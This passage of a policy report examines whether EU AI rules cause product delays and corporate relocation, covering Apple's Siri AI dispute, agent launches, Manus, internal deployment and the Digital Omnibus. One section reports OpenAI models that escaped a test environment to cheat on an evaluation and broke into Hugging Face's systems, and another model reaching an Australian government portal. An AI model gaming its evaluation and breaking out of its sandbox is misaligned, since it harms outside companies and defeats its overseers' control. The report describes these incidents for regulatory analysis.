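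The clean record for early 2026 also leaves out models that developers offered only to selected organisations. GovAI lists three: GPT 5.5 Cyber, Claude Mythos and GPT Rosalind. Anthropic then withdrew Mythos and its public model Fable because of the US export control described earlier, and European customers lost access to Fable as a result. According to RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, the US directive came three days after Anthropic launched Fable 5. GovAI suggests that US national security concerns may now be a bigger barrier for Europeans than regulation.

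GovAI sampled four large American companies, so its findings cannot be generalized to Chinese developers or small ones. It counted only language models, but developers have more reason to withhold individual features and products built on those models. The sample also excludes Apple, whose assistant has been the subject of the loudest dispute of 2026.

### The law in each case

The table lists the best-known cases, including some from outside GovAI's sample or period.

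| Product | What Europeans lacked | Law most likely involved | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Google's Bard, 2023 | The chatbot | Data protection | Late release |
| Claude 3 Opus, 2024 | The web app, in the EU | Possibly data protection | Arrived after 71 days |
| Meta's multimodal Llama models, from 2024 | A licence to use the weights, for users based in the EU | Unclear; probably data protection | Withheld at launch |
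| Apple's Siri AI, 2026 | The assistant on iPhones and iPads, in the EU | Digital Markets Act | Still missing in October 2026 |
| OpenAI's dots, 2026 | The agent | Unclear | Arrived on 2 December 2026 |
| Meta's Muse agent, 2026 | The agent | Unclear | Still missing on 3 December 2026 |

Bard's delay is the easiest to explain because both the regulator's objection and Google's response were public. CEPA, a think tank in Washington, reports that Google postponed the chatbot after Ireland's Data Protection Commission raised concerns.

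The API release of Claude 3 Opus on the same day rules out a legal bar on the model itself, and the AI Act was not yet in force. Data protection law is a plausible explanation because a company that runs a consumer app handles its users' conversations directly. But Anthropic may just have needed time to prepare a consumer product for more countries.

Meta's decision to withhold its multimodal Llama models, which take images as well as text, is harder to attribute to one law. Meta published the weights but excluded people and companies based in the EU from the licence. ActuIA, a French site that covers AI, says Meta preferred this to facing the GDPR, the AI Act and the Digital Markets Act at once. Of the three, GovAI's results suggest that data protection law is the most likely reason. Images raise more data protection problems than text does, and Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, had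 the highest rate of delayed and withheld releases of the four companies, at about 26% in the EU and 15% in the UK. The AI Act's duties for such models were still about a year away, so in 2024 they could only have mattered as a future burden.

Because copies of the weights stay online, a careful European company loses the model and a careless one doesn't.

### Apple and the Digital Markets Act

On 8 June 2026 Apple unveiled Siri AI, an assistant that can search a user's messages, emails and photos and answer questions about what is on the screen. The same day it announced that iPhones and iPads in the EU would not get it, blaming the Digital Markets Act (DMA), a competition law for the largest technology platforms. The DMA would require Apple to give rival assistants the same access to the operating system and apps that Siri AI has.

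Apple objected that the Commission's "extreme interpretation" of the law would give any assistant direct access to private data without essential protections, Business Standard reports. Apple had offered an alternative, the Trusted System Agent, through which rivals would use the same functions more safely. Stan (2026) reports in *For the second time, Apple Intelligence is delayed in Europe* that the Commission rejected both this and an 18-month rollout plan. A Commission spokesman called Apple's argument an excuse to postpone its duties, according to Punto Informatico's *Braccio di ferro tra Apple e UE*.

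The dispute is partly about timing. Launching Siri AI at once while rivals waited up to 18 months for equal access would have given Apple the sort of head start the DMA exists to prevent. But if rivals had gained access before Apple built the protections, some users might have handed their messages to an assistant that misused them. An independent security review of the Trusted System Agent would help settle how much of the 18 months Apple needed.

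Europeans can use Siri AI on Macs and the Vision Pro headset, but not on iPhones. The GDPR and the AI Act apply to the assistant on both Macs and iPhones, so neither can explain why Apple released it on one and withheld it on the other. The obvious difference is the DMA's access duties, which Apple blames. The evidence for which law is responsible is much stronger here than in any of the other cases.

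Talks have not resolved the dispute. The launch was still blocked after a video call on 30 June between Henna Virkkunen of the Commission and Apple's Tim Cook, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *EU tech chief and Tim Cook hold ‘constructive’ talks*. Apple released its new phone software on 14 September without Siri AI for the EU. In June it had promised the assistant on the Apple Watch there, but Laurence explains in *Siri AI en Europe* that by October the watch lacked it too, because it depends on the iPhone. Apple had still given no date, according to Infobae's *Apple aplazaría varios meses la llegada de Siri AI* (2026).

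The Bloomberg journalist Mark Gurman thinks Europeans will have to wait at least about five months, until February or March 2027. He bases this on Apple Intelligence, an earlier set of AI features that came to other markets in October 2024 and to European iPhones at the end of March 2025.

### The agents of autumn 2026

Meta launched Muse on 8 September, OpenAI launched dots late that month, and Anthropic released a research preview of Claude Duet on 21 October. All three are AI agents that keep working on a user's tasks in the background, and none was available to consumers in the EU at launch.

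OpenAI opened dots to the EU on 2 December, about two months after the first launch. Muse and Duet had not reached European consumers by 3 December, according to *OpenAI Takes Dots to ChatGPT Plus Users Worldwide* (Faisal, 2026), an article on a small technology site.

Several European laws could apply to an agent like this. dpa-AFX's *OpenAI Expands Dots AI To ChatGPT Plus With New Automation* (2026) reports that dots can work on their own virtual computer, draw on a user's past conversations, connect to more than 10,000 services and sign in to websites with saved passwords. These functions involve a lot of personal data, so OpenAI's lawyers would have to consider the GDPR first.

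The AI Act also has transparency duties that apply to more than model providers. Mondaq's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* explains that since 2 August 2026 companies have had to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system and mark generated content so that software can detect it. Systems already on the market had until 2 December to add the marks. Dots reached Europe that day, probably by coincidence, since OpenAI launched them too late to benefit from the extra time.

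The third law is the Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms and search engines. On 31 August the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine. According to *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026), ChatGPT's search function has 159.1 million users and now needs risk assessments, independent audits and measures to reduce the risks. Vermeulen and Lemoine expect many questions about the designation to stay open until the Commission's supervision is under way. One of them could easily be how far the designation affects an agent that searches the web for its user.

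None of these laws was relaxed between September and December. If one of them delayed dots, OpenAI must have used the time to comply or decided to accept the risk. The December release added a view in which users can follow an agent's tasks and stop them. A regulator might well ask for that, but so might customers who use an agent to order groceries.

ChatGPT Wallet, a part of dots that lets an agent make purchases, is still unavailable in Europe. It is limited to users in the United States. European law is an unlikely explanation, because users in Canada and Japan can't get it either.

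### Britain and Switzerland as a comparison

OpenAI extended dots to the European Economic Area (the EU plus Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein), the UK and Switzerland, according to its announcement, quoted in らぼまる's *Dots、ChatGPT Plusで世界中で利用可能に EEA・UK・スイスにも* (2026). Tech.eu's *OpenAI rolls out AI assistant dots in UK* (2026) gives the same date for the UK.

The AI Act does not apply to a product that OpenAI sells only in Britain or Switzerland. If the Act had been the problem, OpenAI could have launched in London and Zurich in September and left out only the EU. Its decision to wait everywhere suggests a shared cause, which could be data protection law, since it is similar in all three places, or a commercial plan that treats Europe as one region. The same reasoning applies to Sora, OpenAI's video generator, which was missing from both the EU and the UK in January 2025 (Fortune, 2025).

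A calculation shows how far this should change someone's mind. Suppose an analyst starts with a 30% chance that the AI Act is the main cause of a delay. She thinks a developer worried mainly about the Act would hold back Britain and Switzerland as well 40% of the time, because a single European launch is convenient. A developer with some other reason would do so 80% of the time. When she learns that the delay covers all three places, her estimate should fall to

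(0.3 × 0.4) / (0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.8) ≈ 18%

That is lower than 30% but far from zero. The result depends mostly on the 40%, and there are good reasons not to set it much lower. A company may have one legal team and one launch plan for the whole of Europe. Britain and Switzerland are also small markets, so a separate early launch there may not be worth the trouble. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), on British AI regulation, makes the related point that some companies might leave the UK market if the UK imposed requirements they did not already meet elsewhere. Finally, a Swiss firm with German customers could trigger the Act's rule on output used in the EU.

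The opposite pattern, a delay in the EU but not in Britain, would raise the analyst's estimate to 56% on the same assumptions. Raising it would be a mistake in Apple's case, because the DMA is also an EU law, and in the case of Claude 3 Opus, because Anthropic released it before the AI Act was in force. An EU-only delay shows that something specific to the EU contributed, but stricter enforcement of the GDPR is enough to cause one.

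### Arbitrage, caution, bargaining or a staged release

According to CEPA, European policymakers have long suspected that companies delay launches to make a political point, while the companies insist that they are being prudent. The two kinds of delay look much the same from outside, but they differ in what the company does during the delay and what ends it.

| Explanation | What would support it |
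| --- | --- |
| Staged release | The product is also missing from countries with light rules, and the company set the order of launches before any legal problem arose |
| Caution | The company consults regulators or changes the product, then releases it once the legal position is clearer |
| Bargaining | The company could comply at a reasonable cost but holds out publicly, and releases the product after winning a concession |
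| Arbitrage | The company keeps the benefit of European demand while arranging for a lighter rule to apply |

Most of the cases don't fit the last row well, because a company that withholds a product gives up its customers. Meta's Llama licences come closest. European users can still get the weights and may add to the models' popularity, while Meta can argue that it never offered the models in the EU. Anthropic's early API release could be a milder example, since Anthropic earned money from European developers while they, not Anthropic, ran the apps that consumers used. But AI companies often sell to developers first for ordinary commercial reasons, so only Anthropic's internal planning could show whether the law influenced the release.

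Apple's case has the most signs of bargaining. Gurman believes Apple is using the assistant's absence to pressure the Commission, hoping that frustrated customers will turn against the rules. Apple also published a statement attacking the regulator in the EU, whereas in China, where Siri AI is missing too, it said only that it was working through local regulatory requirements.

Some evidence counts against the view that Apple is withholding the feature to put pressure on regulators. Apple sells the same phones in Europe without one of their main new features, which is an expensive way to lobby, and Gurman doubts that people care enough about Siri for the pressure to work. Apple could also face an investigation and a heavy fine. But caution and bargaining are compatible, since a company may sincerely believe that a rule endangers its users' data and still choose the moment of greatest publicity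 to complain about it.

How the dispute ends should be better evidence of why Apple delayed Siri AI in the EU than how it began. If Apple releases it there after building access for rivals, the delay was mostly the time Apple needed to comply. If Apple releases the same software after the Commission drops a demand, bargaining becomes the better explanation. Apple Intelligence reached European iPhones while the DMA was still in force, which suggests that an Apple delay can end without a change in the law, but it doesn't settle which explanation is right.

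Staged releases explain much of the delay for the agents. OpenAI first limited dots to its more expensive plans in selected markets, and Anthropic called Duet a research preview. Companies often start small with a new and demanding product. All three developers face the same European laws, yet only OpenAI had launched for consumers by early December, so the law alone can't explain the timing. Each company's product, preparation and willingness to take risks must have mattered too.

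### After enforcement of the AI Act began

No developer seems to have publicly blamed the AI Act for a delay since the Commission's new powers took effect in August 2026. This is some evidence that the Act is not causing delays, because large companies have been willing to blame EU law publicly, as Apple did in June. Meta predicted, when it refused to sign the Code of Practice, that the Code would hold back advanced models in Europe, so it would have good reason to speak up if the Act were keeping Muse out.

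But a company can also have reasons not to say that the Act delayed a model, because it would be admitting that it could not yet show compliance. OpenAI and Anthropic were answering the AI Office's questions about their safety practices that autumn, and neither would have gained much by announcing which duties it found hard to meet.

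## Where companies train, test and base themselves

There is little sign that AI safety rules have caused a leading laboratory, a large training run or a data centre to move. The United States was well ahead in AI development before the EU passed the AI Act, and electricity, money, chips and staff probably matter more to a developer choosing a site. The clearest examples of companies moving across borders are Chinese, but they did so to get around American restrictions on chips and investment.

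### Where the models and computing clusters are

By 2018, American developers had released 237 AI models and developers in Europe and Central Asia had released 127, according to Stanford HAI's *Policy and Governance* (2026), a chapter of Stanford University's yearly AI Index. By 2025, the totals were 1,618 and 666. The American lead grew, but it was already almost two to one in 2018, before the European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021.

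These totals include small models, so they don't show who makes the most capable ones. The European figure also covers countries outside the EU, and British developers alone account for 229 of the 666 models.

China's total rose from 151 models in 2022 to 849 in 2025. The country began requiring security assessments for public chatbots during those years, so strict rules at home are evidently compatible with fast growth. By March 2026 the best American model led the best Chinese one by only 2.7%, according to Stanford HAI's *2026 AI Index Report* (2026).

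The same report counts 5,427 data centres in the United States, more than ten times as many as in any other country. A small building and a giant cluster each count as one, so the total is a rough guide to computing power. State-backed AI supercomputers are spread more evenly, with 85 in China, 44 in Europe and Central Asia, and 41 in North America. But private companies own most of the world's large-scale AI computing capacity.

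### Electricity, money and staff

Suppose Halden AI, the invented developer from the earlier sections, needs a data centre that draws 100 megawatts all year, and that electricity costs €50 more per megawatt-hour near Stockholm than in Texas. The price difference is an assumption. Over a year it would cost Halden

100 MW × 8,760 hours × €50 = €43.8 million

Moving to Texas would save Halden €43.8 million, about 31 times the highest compliance cost in The Future Society's estimates (€1.4 million for a model trained with 10^26 FLOP). The move would save none of the compliance cost if Halden still sold the model in Europe. If electricity were cheaper in Sweden, the same calculation would favour staying.

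The supply of electricity can matter as much as its price, because cheap power is no use to a site without a grid connection. The world's AI data centres can already draw 29.6 gigawatts, about as much as New York state at peak demand, according to Stanford HAI's *Research and Development*.

Money is even more concentrated than computing power. According to the *Policy and Governance* chapter, private investors put $285.9 billion into AI in the United States in 2025. European governments' AI contracts from 2013 to 2024 totaled about $3.7 billion. Public contracts and private investment differ, but the comparison shows how little European governments could do to make up for a shortage of private capital.

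Chips are a constraint everywhere because one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost all the leading ones. European developers can buy them if they can pay, but Chinese developers also face US export controls.

The figures on staff fit less well with the theory that light regulation attracts AI work. The United States still has more AI researchers and developers than any other country, but the number moving there has fallen by 89% since 2017, and by 80% in the last year alone, according to Stanford HAI's *Inside the AI Index* (2026). If a lack of AI rules strongly attracted them, more should have moved there after President Trump revoked the 2023 order. The fall does not rule out such an effect, because immigration policy and better jobs elsewhere could have outweighed it.

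American developers are also building abroad. OpenAI's Stargate data-centre project has partnerships in the United Arab Emirates, Britain, Argentina, South Korea, India and Norway. South Korea's binding AI law evidently did not deter OpenAI. Governments want computing power within their borders, and their offers of land, electricity and customers can attract a data centre whatever the local AI rules.

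### European companies that consider leaving

The best-known survey on companies leaving Europe dates from 2022, when the AI Act was still a draft. The German initiative appliedAI, working with several national AI associations, surveyed 113 start-ups in the EU. Sixteen per cent, or about 18 companies, said they were considering stopping AI development or moving outside the EU.

This is weak evidence of relocation. The answer combined two very different decisions, so nobody can tell how many of the 18 were considering a move, and considering a move doesn't commit a company to making one. The companies were also reacting to a draft that changed a lot before it became law, and they had an interest in making it sound costly.

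Company records would be better evidence, but a register would show a company's new address in Delaware without the reason for it. European founders often set up an American parent company because American investors prefer one, while the engineers stay where they are. To attribute such a move to the AI Act, a researcher would need the founders' explanation, and preferably a comparison with similar companies in Britain or Switzerland.

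American laboratories have meanwhile opened offices in the EU. OpenAI announced one in Munich in February 2025. Anthropic announced offices in Paris and Munich that November, three months after the Act's duties for general-purpose models began. Many staff in such offices sell to local customers, so the openings are stronger evidence that Europe is an attractive market than that it is a good place to train models. They are also evidence against the claim that the Act makes companies afraid to employ people there. Mistral AI, the best-known developer in the EU, still has its headquarters in Paris.

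### Training on chips outside China

US export controls restrict which AI chips companies may send to China, but in 2025 they generally did not stop Chinese companies from renting the same chips in other countries. That November, the Financial Times reported that Alibaba and ByteDance were training their latest models in Southeast Asian data centres, where they could use Nvidia chips that they could not buy in China.

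This is regulatory arbitrage in the strict sense. The companies kept their customers and kept training large models, but trained them where a restriction did not apply. They gained much more than reduced paperwork, since without those chips a developer's model may be weaker or take much longer to arrive.

Training in Malaysia doesn't help a Chinese developer avoid AI safety rules. The developer still needs a security assessment to open a chatbot to the Chinese public, and must still comply with the AI Act if it places the model on the EU market. Offshore training therefore shows that developers will move a training run when a rule depends on location and the benefit is large, but not that they would move one to avoid a safety test.

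China's export proposal of October 2026 could make training abroad harder, because a company might need a licence to send a leading model's code to a foreign data centre.

### Manus

Butterfly Effect, the company behind Manus, moved its headquarters as well as its computing. Manus is an AI agent that browses the web and writes reports. The company was founded in 2022 and had offices in Beijing and Wuhan, according to *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026).

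In May 2025 the American venture capital firm Benchmark led a $75 million investment in Manus. Manus then closed its Chinese offices, laid off staff and moved to Singapore. China Money Network's *China Blocks Meta-Manus Deal Amid Tightened Investment Rules* (2026) explains that incorporating there let the parent company get around US restrictions on investment in Chinese AI firms. Those restrictions depend on a company's ties to China, so incorporating elsewhere could help a company avoid them, though it would not help with the AI Act.

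Manus had little to gain from the move as far as China's chatbot rules were concerned, because they already exempted services sold only abroad.

Meta announced in December 2025 that it was buying Manus for more than $2 billion. Chinese regulators began reviewing the deal in January, and in March authorities stopped two of Manus's co-founders from leaving the country, according to The Decoder's *China blocks Meta's $2 billion acquisition of AI startup Manus*. In April China's economic planning agency ordered the companies to cancel the completed deal. A person briefed on the decision told the Financial Times that it was meant to deter similar sales and to gain leverage before a summit between Xi Jinping and Donald Trump.

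Meta had said that its purchase of Manus complied with the law, but the companies carried out China's order to reverse it. *Manus splits from Meta after China orders reversal of $2bn deal* (2026) reports that Manus told users on 11 August that it was returning to independence "to comply with regulatory requirements in specific parts of the world". It asked affected users to back up their work before it deleted data created since the purchase.

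By the start of September, the founders were again running Manus as an independent company. Its ownership was still unsettled, and China Money Network's *Manus Resumes Independent Operations After China Blocks Meta’s $2 Billion Deal* (2026) mentions discussions about the Chinese company Tencent becoming its largest shareholder.

The move to Singapore opened the way to American investment in Manus, but China could still restrict the founders' travel and treat the sale as a loss of Chinese technology. Other Chinese founders can learn that basing a company abroad does not put it beyond China's control if they or their families still live in China. An American or European founder who moved to avoid AI safety rules would be much less likely to face this kind of response.

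### A model that never goes on sale

Developers can keep a model outside a law that depends on sales without moving, by using it only internally. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the AI Act*, examines whether the EU's rules cover a model that only its developer's staff can use. He notes that OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before releasing it. A developer could also keep a model internal permanently and use it to write code or help train its successor.

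The AI Act treats models differently from AI systems, the products built on them. It applies to providers that place systems on the EU market or put them into service in the EU, and "putting into service" expressly includes supplying a system for the provider's own use. For general-purpose models, the Act mentions only placing on the market.

Pistillo's best argument for covering internal models rests on Recital 97, which treats a model as placed on the market once its provider builds it into a system and puts that system into service. Developers usually do this when they give a model to their staff, because a model without access to files or computers isn't much use. On this reading, if Halden's engineers in Lyon start using an unreleased coding agent, Halden has placed the underlying model on the EU market.

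But the same recital makes an exception for a provider's own model when the provider uses it for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. Pistillo mentions this only in a footnote, although it is probably the strongest reply to his argument. Whether the exception applies then depends on the meaning of "essential". Halden could say that its engineers were able to write software before they had the agent. The AI Office could answer that Halden now relies on the agent to build the model it sells.

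The Commission's guidelines take the same approach. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked* lists their examples of placing a model on the market, which include using it for internal processes that are essential to a product or service for third parties or that affect people's rights in the EU. A model that Halden uses to screen job applicants in Lyon would probably qualify because it affects the applicants' rights. The guidelines are much less helpful to developers on research. The Commission had promised to clarify which duties apply before a model reaches the market, but Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) found no significant explanation in the final text.

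The Act's exclusion for research and testing, in Article 2(8), ends once a developer puts a system into service. Article 2(6) also excludes models and systems that a developer makes and uses only for scientific research and development. Pistillo reads Article 2(6) narrowly, borrowing a distinction from the EU's chemicals law between laboratory work under controlled conditions and research aimed at a product. On his reading, a small model trained to study how deception arises would be scientific, but a system that finds ways to use chips more efficiently would be aimed at a product. He accepts that scale is a poor test, since the Large Hadron Collider is enormous but scientific. Purpose is also hard to judge, because basic research may end up in next year's model.

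The table applies these arguments to a model that Halden has trained in Texas and has no plans to sell.

| How Halden uses the model | Best argument that the AI Act applies | Best argument that it does not |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Engineers in Lyon use it to write code | Halden has put a system into service in the EU, so the model counts as placed on the market | The use is purely internal and not essential to Halden's products |
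| Engineers in Texas use it and send the results to Lyon | The Act covers foreign systems whose output is used in the EU | That rule covers systems, and the model itself never reached the EU market |
| Engineers in Texas use it to train a second model, which Halden sells in Europe | The first model was essential to a product sold in the EU | Only the second model was placed on the market |
| Staff in Texas use it, and nothing reaches the EU | None that is convincing | There is no use, output or sale in the EU |
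| Researchers are still testing it and nobody else uses it | Weak, unless the test has effects in the EU | Article 2(8) excludes testing |

Some accounts overstate how settled the law is. Pistillo calls it an open question whether the Act covers internal systems with only narrow exceptions, but Ansari's *Beyond Training* credits him with establishing that it does.

The Code of Practice covers earlier stages of a model's development. The *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) describes evaluations as integral "along the entire model lifecycle", and signatories commit to continue a model's development or use only if they judge its risks acceptable. The Code also treats a model's ability to automate AI research as a source of systemic risk. If Halden plans to sell its next model in Europe, these commitments apply well before release. But the Code explains how to comply with the Act and cannot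 extend it, so a signatory could reasonably argue that the commitments don't cover a model outside the Act's scope.

A US company can thus lawfully avoid the EU's duties for its most capable model, at least if it also keeps the model away from its European staff. Losing the revenue from selling the model limits the appeal, which would grow if using a model to speed up research became worth more than selling it. California's SB 53 already covers internal use by large developers, so a company that avoids the EU's duties may still have to give California a summary of the risks.

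### Tests that reached other countries

In July 2026 two OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. According to Stan, the models were trying to cheat on their evaluation. Hugging Face is headquartered in New York and has a large office in Paris, so an American developer's test harmed a company with staff and customers on both sides of the Atlantic.

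American and French authorities can investigate a break-in under ordinary computer-crime law. But these laws generally require proof that a person intended the unauthorised access, which is difficult to show when a company's AI agent broke in without being asked to. They are also designed to punish break-ins afterwards, while a safety regulator would want to know how the company runs its tests.

The break-in happened before the AI Office's enforcement powers began on 2 August, but the Office has since questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about such incidents. One of the two models was Sol, then OpenAI's flagship. If Sol was already on sale in the EU, the AI Office has a better case than it would for an unreleased model, because providers of systemic-risk models must manage the risks throughout a model's life.

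In June, a model under test had also reached an Australian government portal. The harm fell outside both the United States and the EU. Australian authorities can investigate access to a government system, but computer-crime law doesn't let them supervise a foreign laboratory's tests. The AI Office would struggle to claim authority over the effects in Australia, although it could treat the incident as evidence about a model that the developer also sells in Europe. The US government had no frontier AI statute to enforce.

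These incidents weaken the case for tying safety duties to where a model is sold. A model can damage systems in a country where it has never been sold, even if its developer has no office there. A rule tied to where a model is tested would apply to the developer earlier, but the developer could avoid it by testing elsewhere. Most leading American laboratories already test in the United States, where the federal government imposes no such rule, so they have had no reason to move their tests.

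### Duties on cloud providers

Some researchers want to regulate the companies that rent out computing power, partly because a data centre is much harder to hide or move than a software company. Heim and colleagues propose that these cloud providers secure the models on their machines, keep records of large customers, check customers' claims about their training runs, and cut off those that break the rules.

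They think this is technically feasible up to a point. A cloud provider already has billing records and basic data on how customers use its chips. It can probably use these to tell whether a large job is training a model or running one, and how much compute it has used. It can't see what data went into the training or whether the customer ran a particular safety test without access to the customer's code and data.

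The 2023 US executive order would have required American cloud providers to identify foreign customers and report when those customers trained very capable models. The government could have learned a good deal about Chinese firms' use of American cloud companies, including abroad, but the scheme ended with the order.

Such duties would limit relocation more or less effectively depending on who has to follow them. A US law could cover an American cloud company's data centres in Malaysia, but not those of a Malaysian or Chinese competitor there. A customer that wanted to avoid attention would rent from the competitor. Heim and colleagues therefore think their scheme needs many countries to join.

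This is more feasible than it sounds. Only a few countries have large AI clusters, so an agreement among them would cover most of the chips. Almost all leading chips also come from one manufacturer, so governments that control their export could make record-keeping a condition of supply, though this would work only while buyers had no good alternative.

A customer could also try to split its work. If Halden divided a training run of 3 × 10^26 FLOP equally among four cloud providers, each would see 7.5 × 10^25 FLOP, below a reporting threshold of 10^26. The providers would notice only if they pooled their records. But splitting one run between distant data centres is slow and awkward, so few developers would do it without a strong reason.

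A larger weakness, according to Ansari's review, is that cloud duties work best for training, which involves a few big customers and long jobs. Monitoring the many small requests to a finished model would intrude much more on users' privacy, and cloud providers would not see open-weight models that people run on their own computers.

Cloud records would mainly give the EU better information. They would do little to stop relocation, because the AI Act's duties don't depend on where a company trains. But the AI Office could use them to check the compute figures that developers report, and might discover that a company had trained a very large model and never put it on sale. Heim and colleagues insist that the record-keeping duties should also apply when an AI company uses its own data centres. Otherwise, the records would leave out some of the largest unreleased models.

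## How governments change their own rules under competition

A developer can't escape the AI Act by training its model in Texas, and few developers can afford to stop selling in Europe. Developers can still try to get the law changed by threatening to leave or withhold products, or by asking their home governments to press for lighter rules.

Pressure from a home government can work even if nobody believes the company would leave. If ten developers each spent €50 million on complying with the AI Act, the cost assumed earlier for Halden AI's flagship model, the total would be €500 million, too little to drive them out of Europe. If the EU sold €500 billion of goods a year to the United States, a tariff increase of five percentage points on those goods would add €25 billion a year, 50 times the developers' costs. The EU might give up the rule to spare its carmakers the extra tariff. But American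 buyers would bear part of the tariff, which makes the threat less believable.

The Digital Omnibus on AI, which amended the AI Act in July 2026, is the best test so far of whether pressure can make governments change their AI rules. The EU used it to delay some of the Act's obligations, a year after insisting that it would delay none.

### From "no pause" to a delay

On 3 July 2025, nearly 50 chief executives of large European companies asked the Commission to pause parts of the AI Act for two years, a request known as a "clock-stop". According to Agence Europe's *Despite appeal from industry, European Commission not opening door*, they wanted the pause to cover general-purpose models and high-risk systems, and warned that unclear, overlapping rules could threaten Europe's competitiveness. High-risk systems are AI products for sensitive uses such as hiring and credit scoring, or AI that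 keeps a regulated product such as a lift safe. The signatories included Airbus, BNP Paribas, Carrefour and TotalEnergies, as ActuIA's *Stop the Clock* reports.

The Commission refused the next day, although several EU countries had also pressed for a pause. "There is no stop the clock," its spokesman Thomas Regnier said, according to Zawya's *Artificial intelligence rules to go ahead, no pause, EU Commission says*. But RCR Wireless' *Major European enterprises urge EU to ‘stop the clock’ on AI Act* reports that Henna Virkkunen had said earlier that she would decide by the end of August whether to pause if standards and guidelines were not ready in time. Regnier also indicated that the Commission might delay the Code of Practice until the end of the year, according to IAPP's *European Commission holds firm on AI Act implementation timeline*, but the Commission published it six days later.

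In EDRi's *Open letter* (2025), published on 9 July, 52 experts, academics and organisations opposed any attempt to delay or reopen the AI Act.

In September Yvo Volman, the Commission's director for data, told members of the European Parliament that there would be no "overall moratorium", according to Euronews' *EU Commission rebuffs calls to press pause on AI Act* (2025). This more careful wording left room to delay part of the Act, which the Commission proposed to do on 19 November. Under its proposal, the duties for high-risk systems would have started no more than six or 12 months after the Commission confirmed that standards and other compliance tools were available. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that the Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, rejected this mechanism and chose fixed dates.

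The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) records that the Parliament approved the final text on 16 June 2026 and the Council on 29 June. The law entered into force on 27 July, six days before the first high-risk duties would have applied.

### What the Omnibus changed

| Subject | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| High-risk uses, such as hiring, education and credit | Duties from 2 August 2026 | Duties from 2 December 2027 |
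| High-risk AI in regulated products | Duties from 2 August 2027 | Duties from 2 August 2028 |
| Staff's understanding of AI | Companies must ensure it | Companies must take measures to support it |
| Sexual deepfakes made without consent, and child sexual abuse material | No specific ban | Banned from 2 December 2026 |
| AI Office's sole authority over AI systems | Where one company made both the system and its general-purpose model | Also where companies in the same group made them, and over AI in the largest online platforms and search engines, with some exceptions |
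| Systemic-risk threshold | 10^25 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP |
| Systemic-risk duties | In force since August 2025 | Still in force |

The chief executives had asked for a 24-month delay. They got 16 months for high-risk uses, 12 for regulated products and none for general-purpose models. The EU also weakened a duty already in force, concerning staff's understanding of AI, which had applied since February 2025. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an independent guide to the Act, is otherwise right to conclude that the EU rolled back nothing already in force.

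The new dates also allow arbitrage. A company that places a high-risk system on the market before the duties for that system take effect can keep selling the same type and model without meeting them, as long as it doesn't significantly change the design. If Halden launches a tool for screening job applicants in November 2027, it can sell that version for years, while a competitor that launches in January 2028 has to comply from the start. The advantage probably won't last long for most AI products, because developers update them often.

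The bans go in the opposite direction. They cover systems intended to produce the forbidden material, as well as systems that foreseeably and reproducibly produce it if the provider has not taken reasonable and adequate measures to prevent this. In practice, the provider of a general image generator therefore has a new duty to have safeguards that work against ordinary misuse.

The AI Office's wider authority prevents another kind of arbitrage. National authorities may enforce the same law more or less strictly, and a company that can choose its European base may prefer a lenient country. Halden can't get more lenient supervision this way for a chatbot built on its own model, because the AI Office supervises it wherever in the EU Halden has its office. The Omnibus also gives the Office detailed powers over such systems, including on-site inspections and fines.

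A smaller change removes the Commission's power to approve a code of practice through an implementing act, a binding decision that would have given the code more legal weight. This helps developers that refused to sign the Code of Practice.

### Why the EU delayed the high-risk duties

In the recitals, the EU's legislators attribute the delay mainly to late European technical standards. These standards tell a company in detail how to meet a general duty, for example which tests show that a system is accurate enough. Many of the national authorities that would enforce the duties were also set up late. The legislators concluded that the added costs of keeping the original date would outweigh the benefits.

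Legislators write recitals to justify a law, so these recitals are not neutral evidence, but the details of the delay support them. The Commission's first proposal tied the delay to the arrival of the standards, which would make little sense if it only wanted to give companies more time. The Omnibus also delayed the duties that lacked standards but not those on general-purpose models, for which the Code of Practice was ready. Late standards do not explain why the Omnibus weakened the duty on staff training or simplified the registration of some systems.

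Concern about competitiveness explains these extra changes better. The recitals mention it when calling for standards that serve several EU laws at once. The Omnibus also extends some concessions for small companies to medium-sized ones and leaves AI in industrial machinery mostly to the machinery rules. Foreign companies selling in Europe get the same relief, so a delay does not favour European companies over them in the EU market. But a European start-up that makes most of its sales in the EU has less foreign revenue to pay for compliance.

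Lobbying probably mattered as well. The Commission proposed a delay less than five months after the chief executives asked for one, and the companies that signed were likely to benefit. For example, a bank that uses AI to score borrowers would otherwise have had to comply with the high-risk duties in August 2026. A bank or supermarket chain can't move its European customers elsewhere, so its influence did not depend on a threat to leave. These companies employ many people and had the support of several governments. They failed to win any delay for general-purpose models, which suggests that lobbying worked best where officials already had a practical problem to solve.

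### American pressure on EU digital rules

The Action Plan of July 2025 calls for American diplomats to oppose burdensome AI rules in international bodies, including the OECD, the G7 and the G20. The passage is mostly about Chinese influence in those bodies and proposes no trade measure against the AI Act.

A month later the two sides published their *Joint Statement on a United States-European Union framework* (European Commission, 2025). The EU promises in it to address American concerns about several named laws, including those on deforestation, carbon tariffs and companies' supply chains. Both sides also promise to deal with "unjustified digital trade barriers". The EU's only specific concession under that heading is a promise not to introduce network usage fees, which online services would pay telecoms companies for carrying their traffic. The statement does not mention the AI Act, the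 DMA or the Digital Services Act (DSA).

The United States had wanted more and had pressed aggressively for changes to the EU's digital rules, according to PYMNTS's *EU Tech Regs Survive, For Now, in Trade Agreement With US* (2025). Brussels Signal (2025), citing the Financial Times, reports that this disagreement helped to delay the statement. The EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said the digital laws were "kept out of the trade talks". But the framework is not legally binding, as GMF's *Trade Explainer* (2025) notes, and the United States soon raised the digital rules again.

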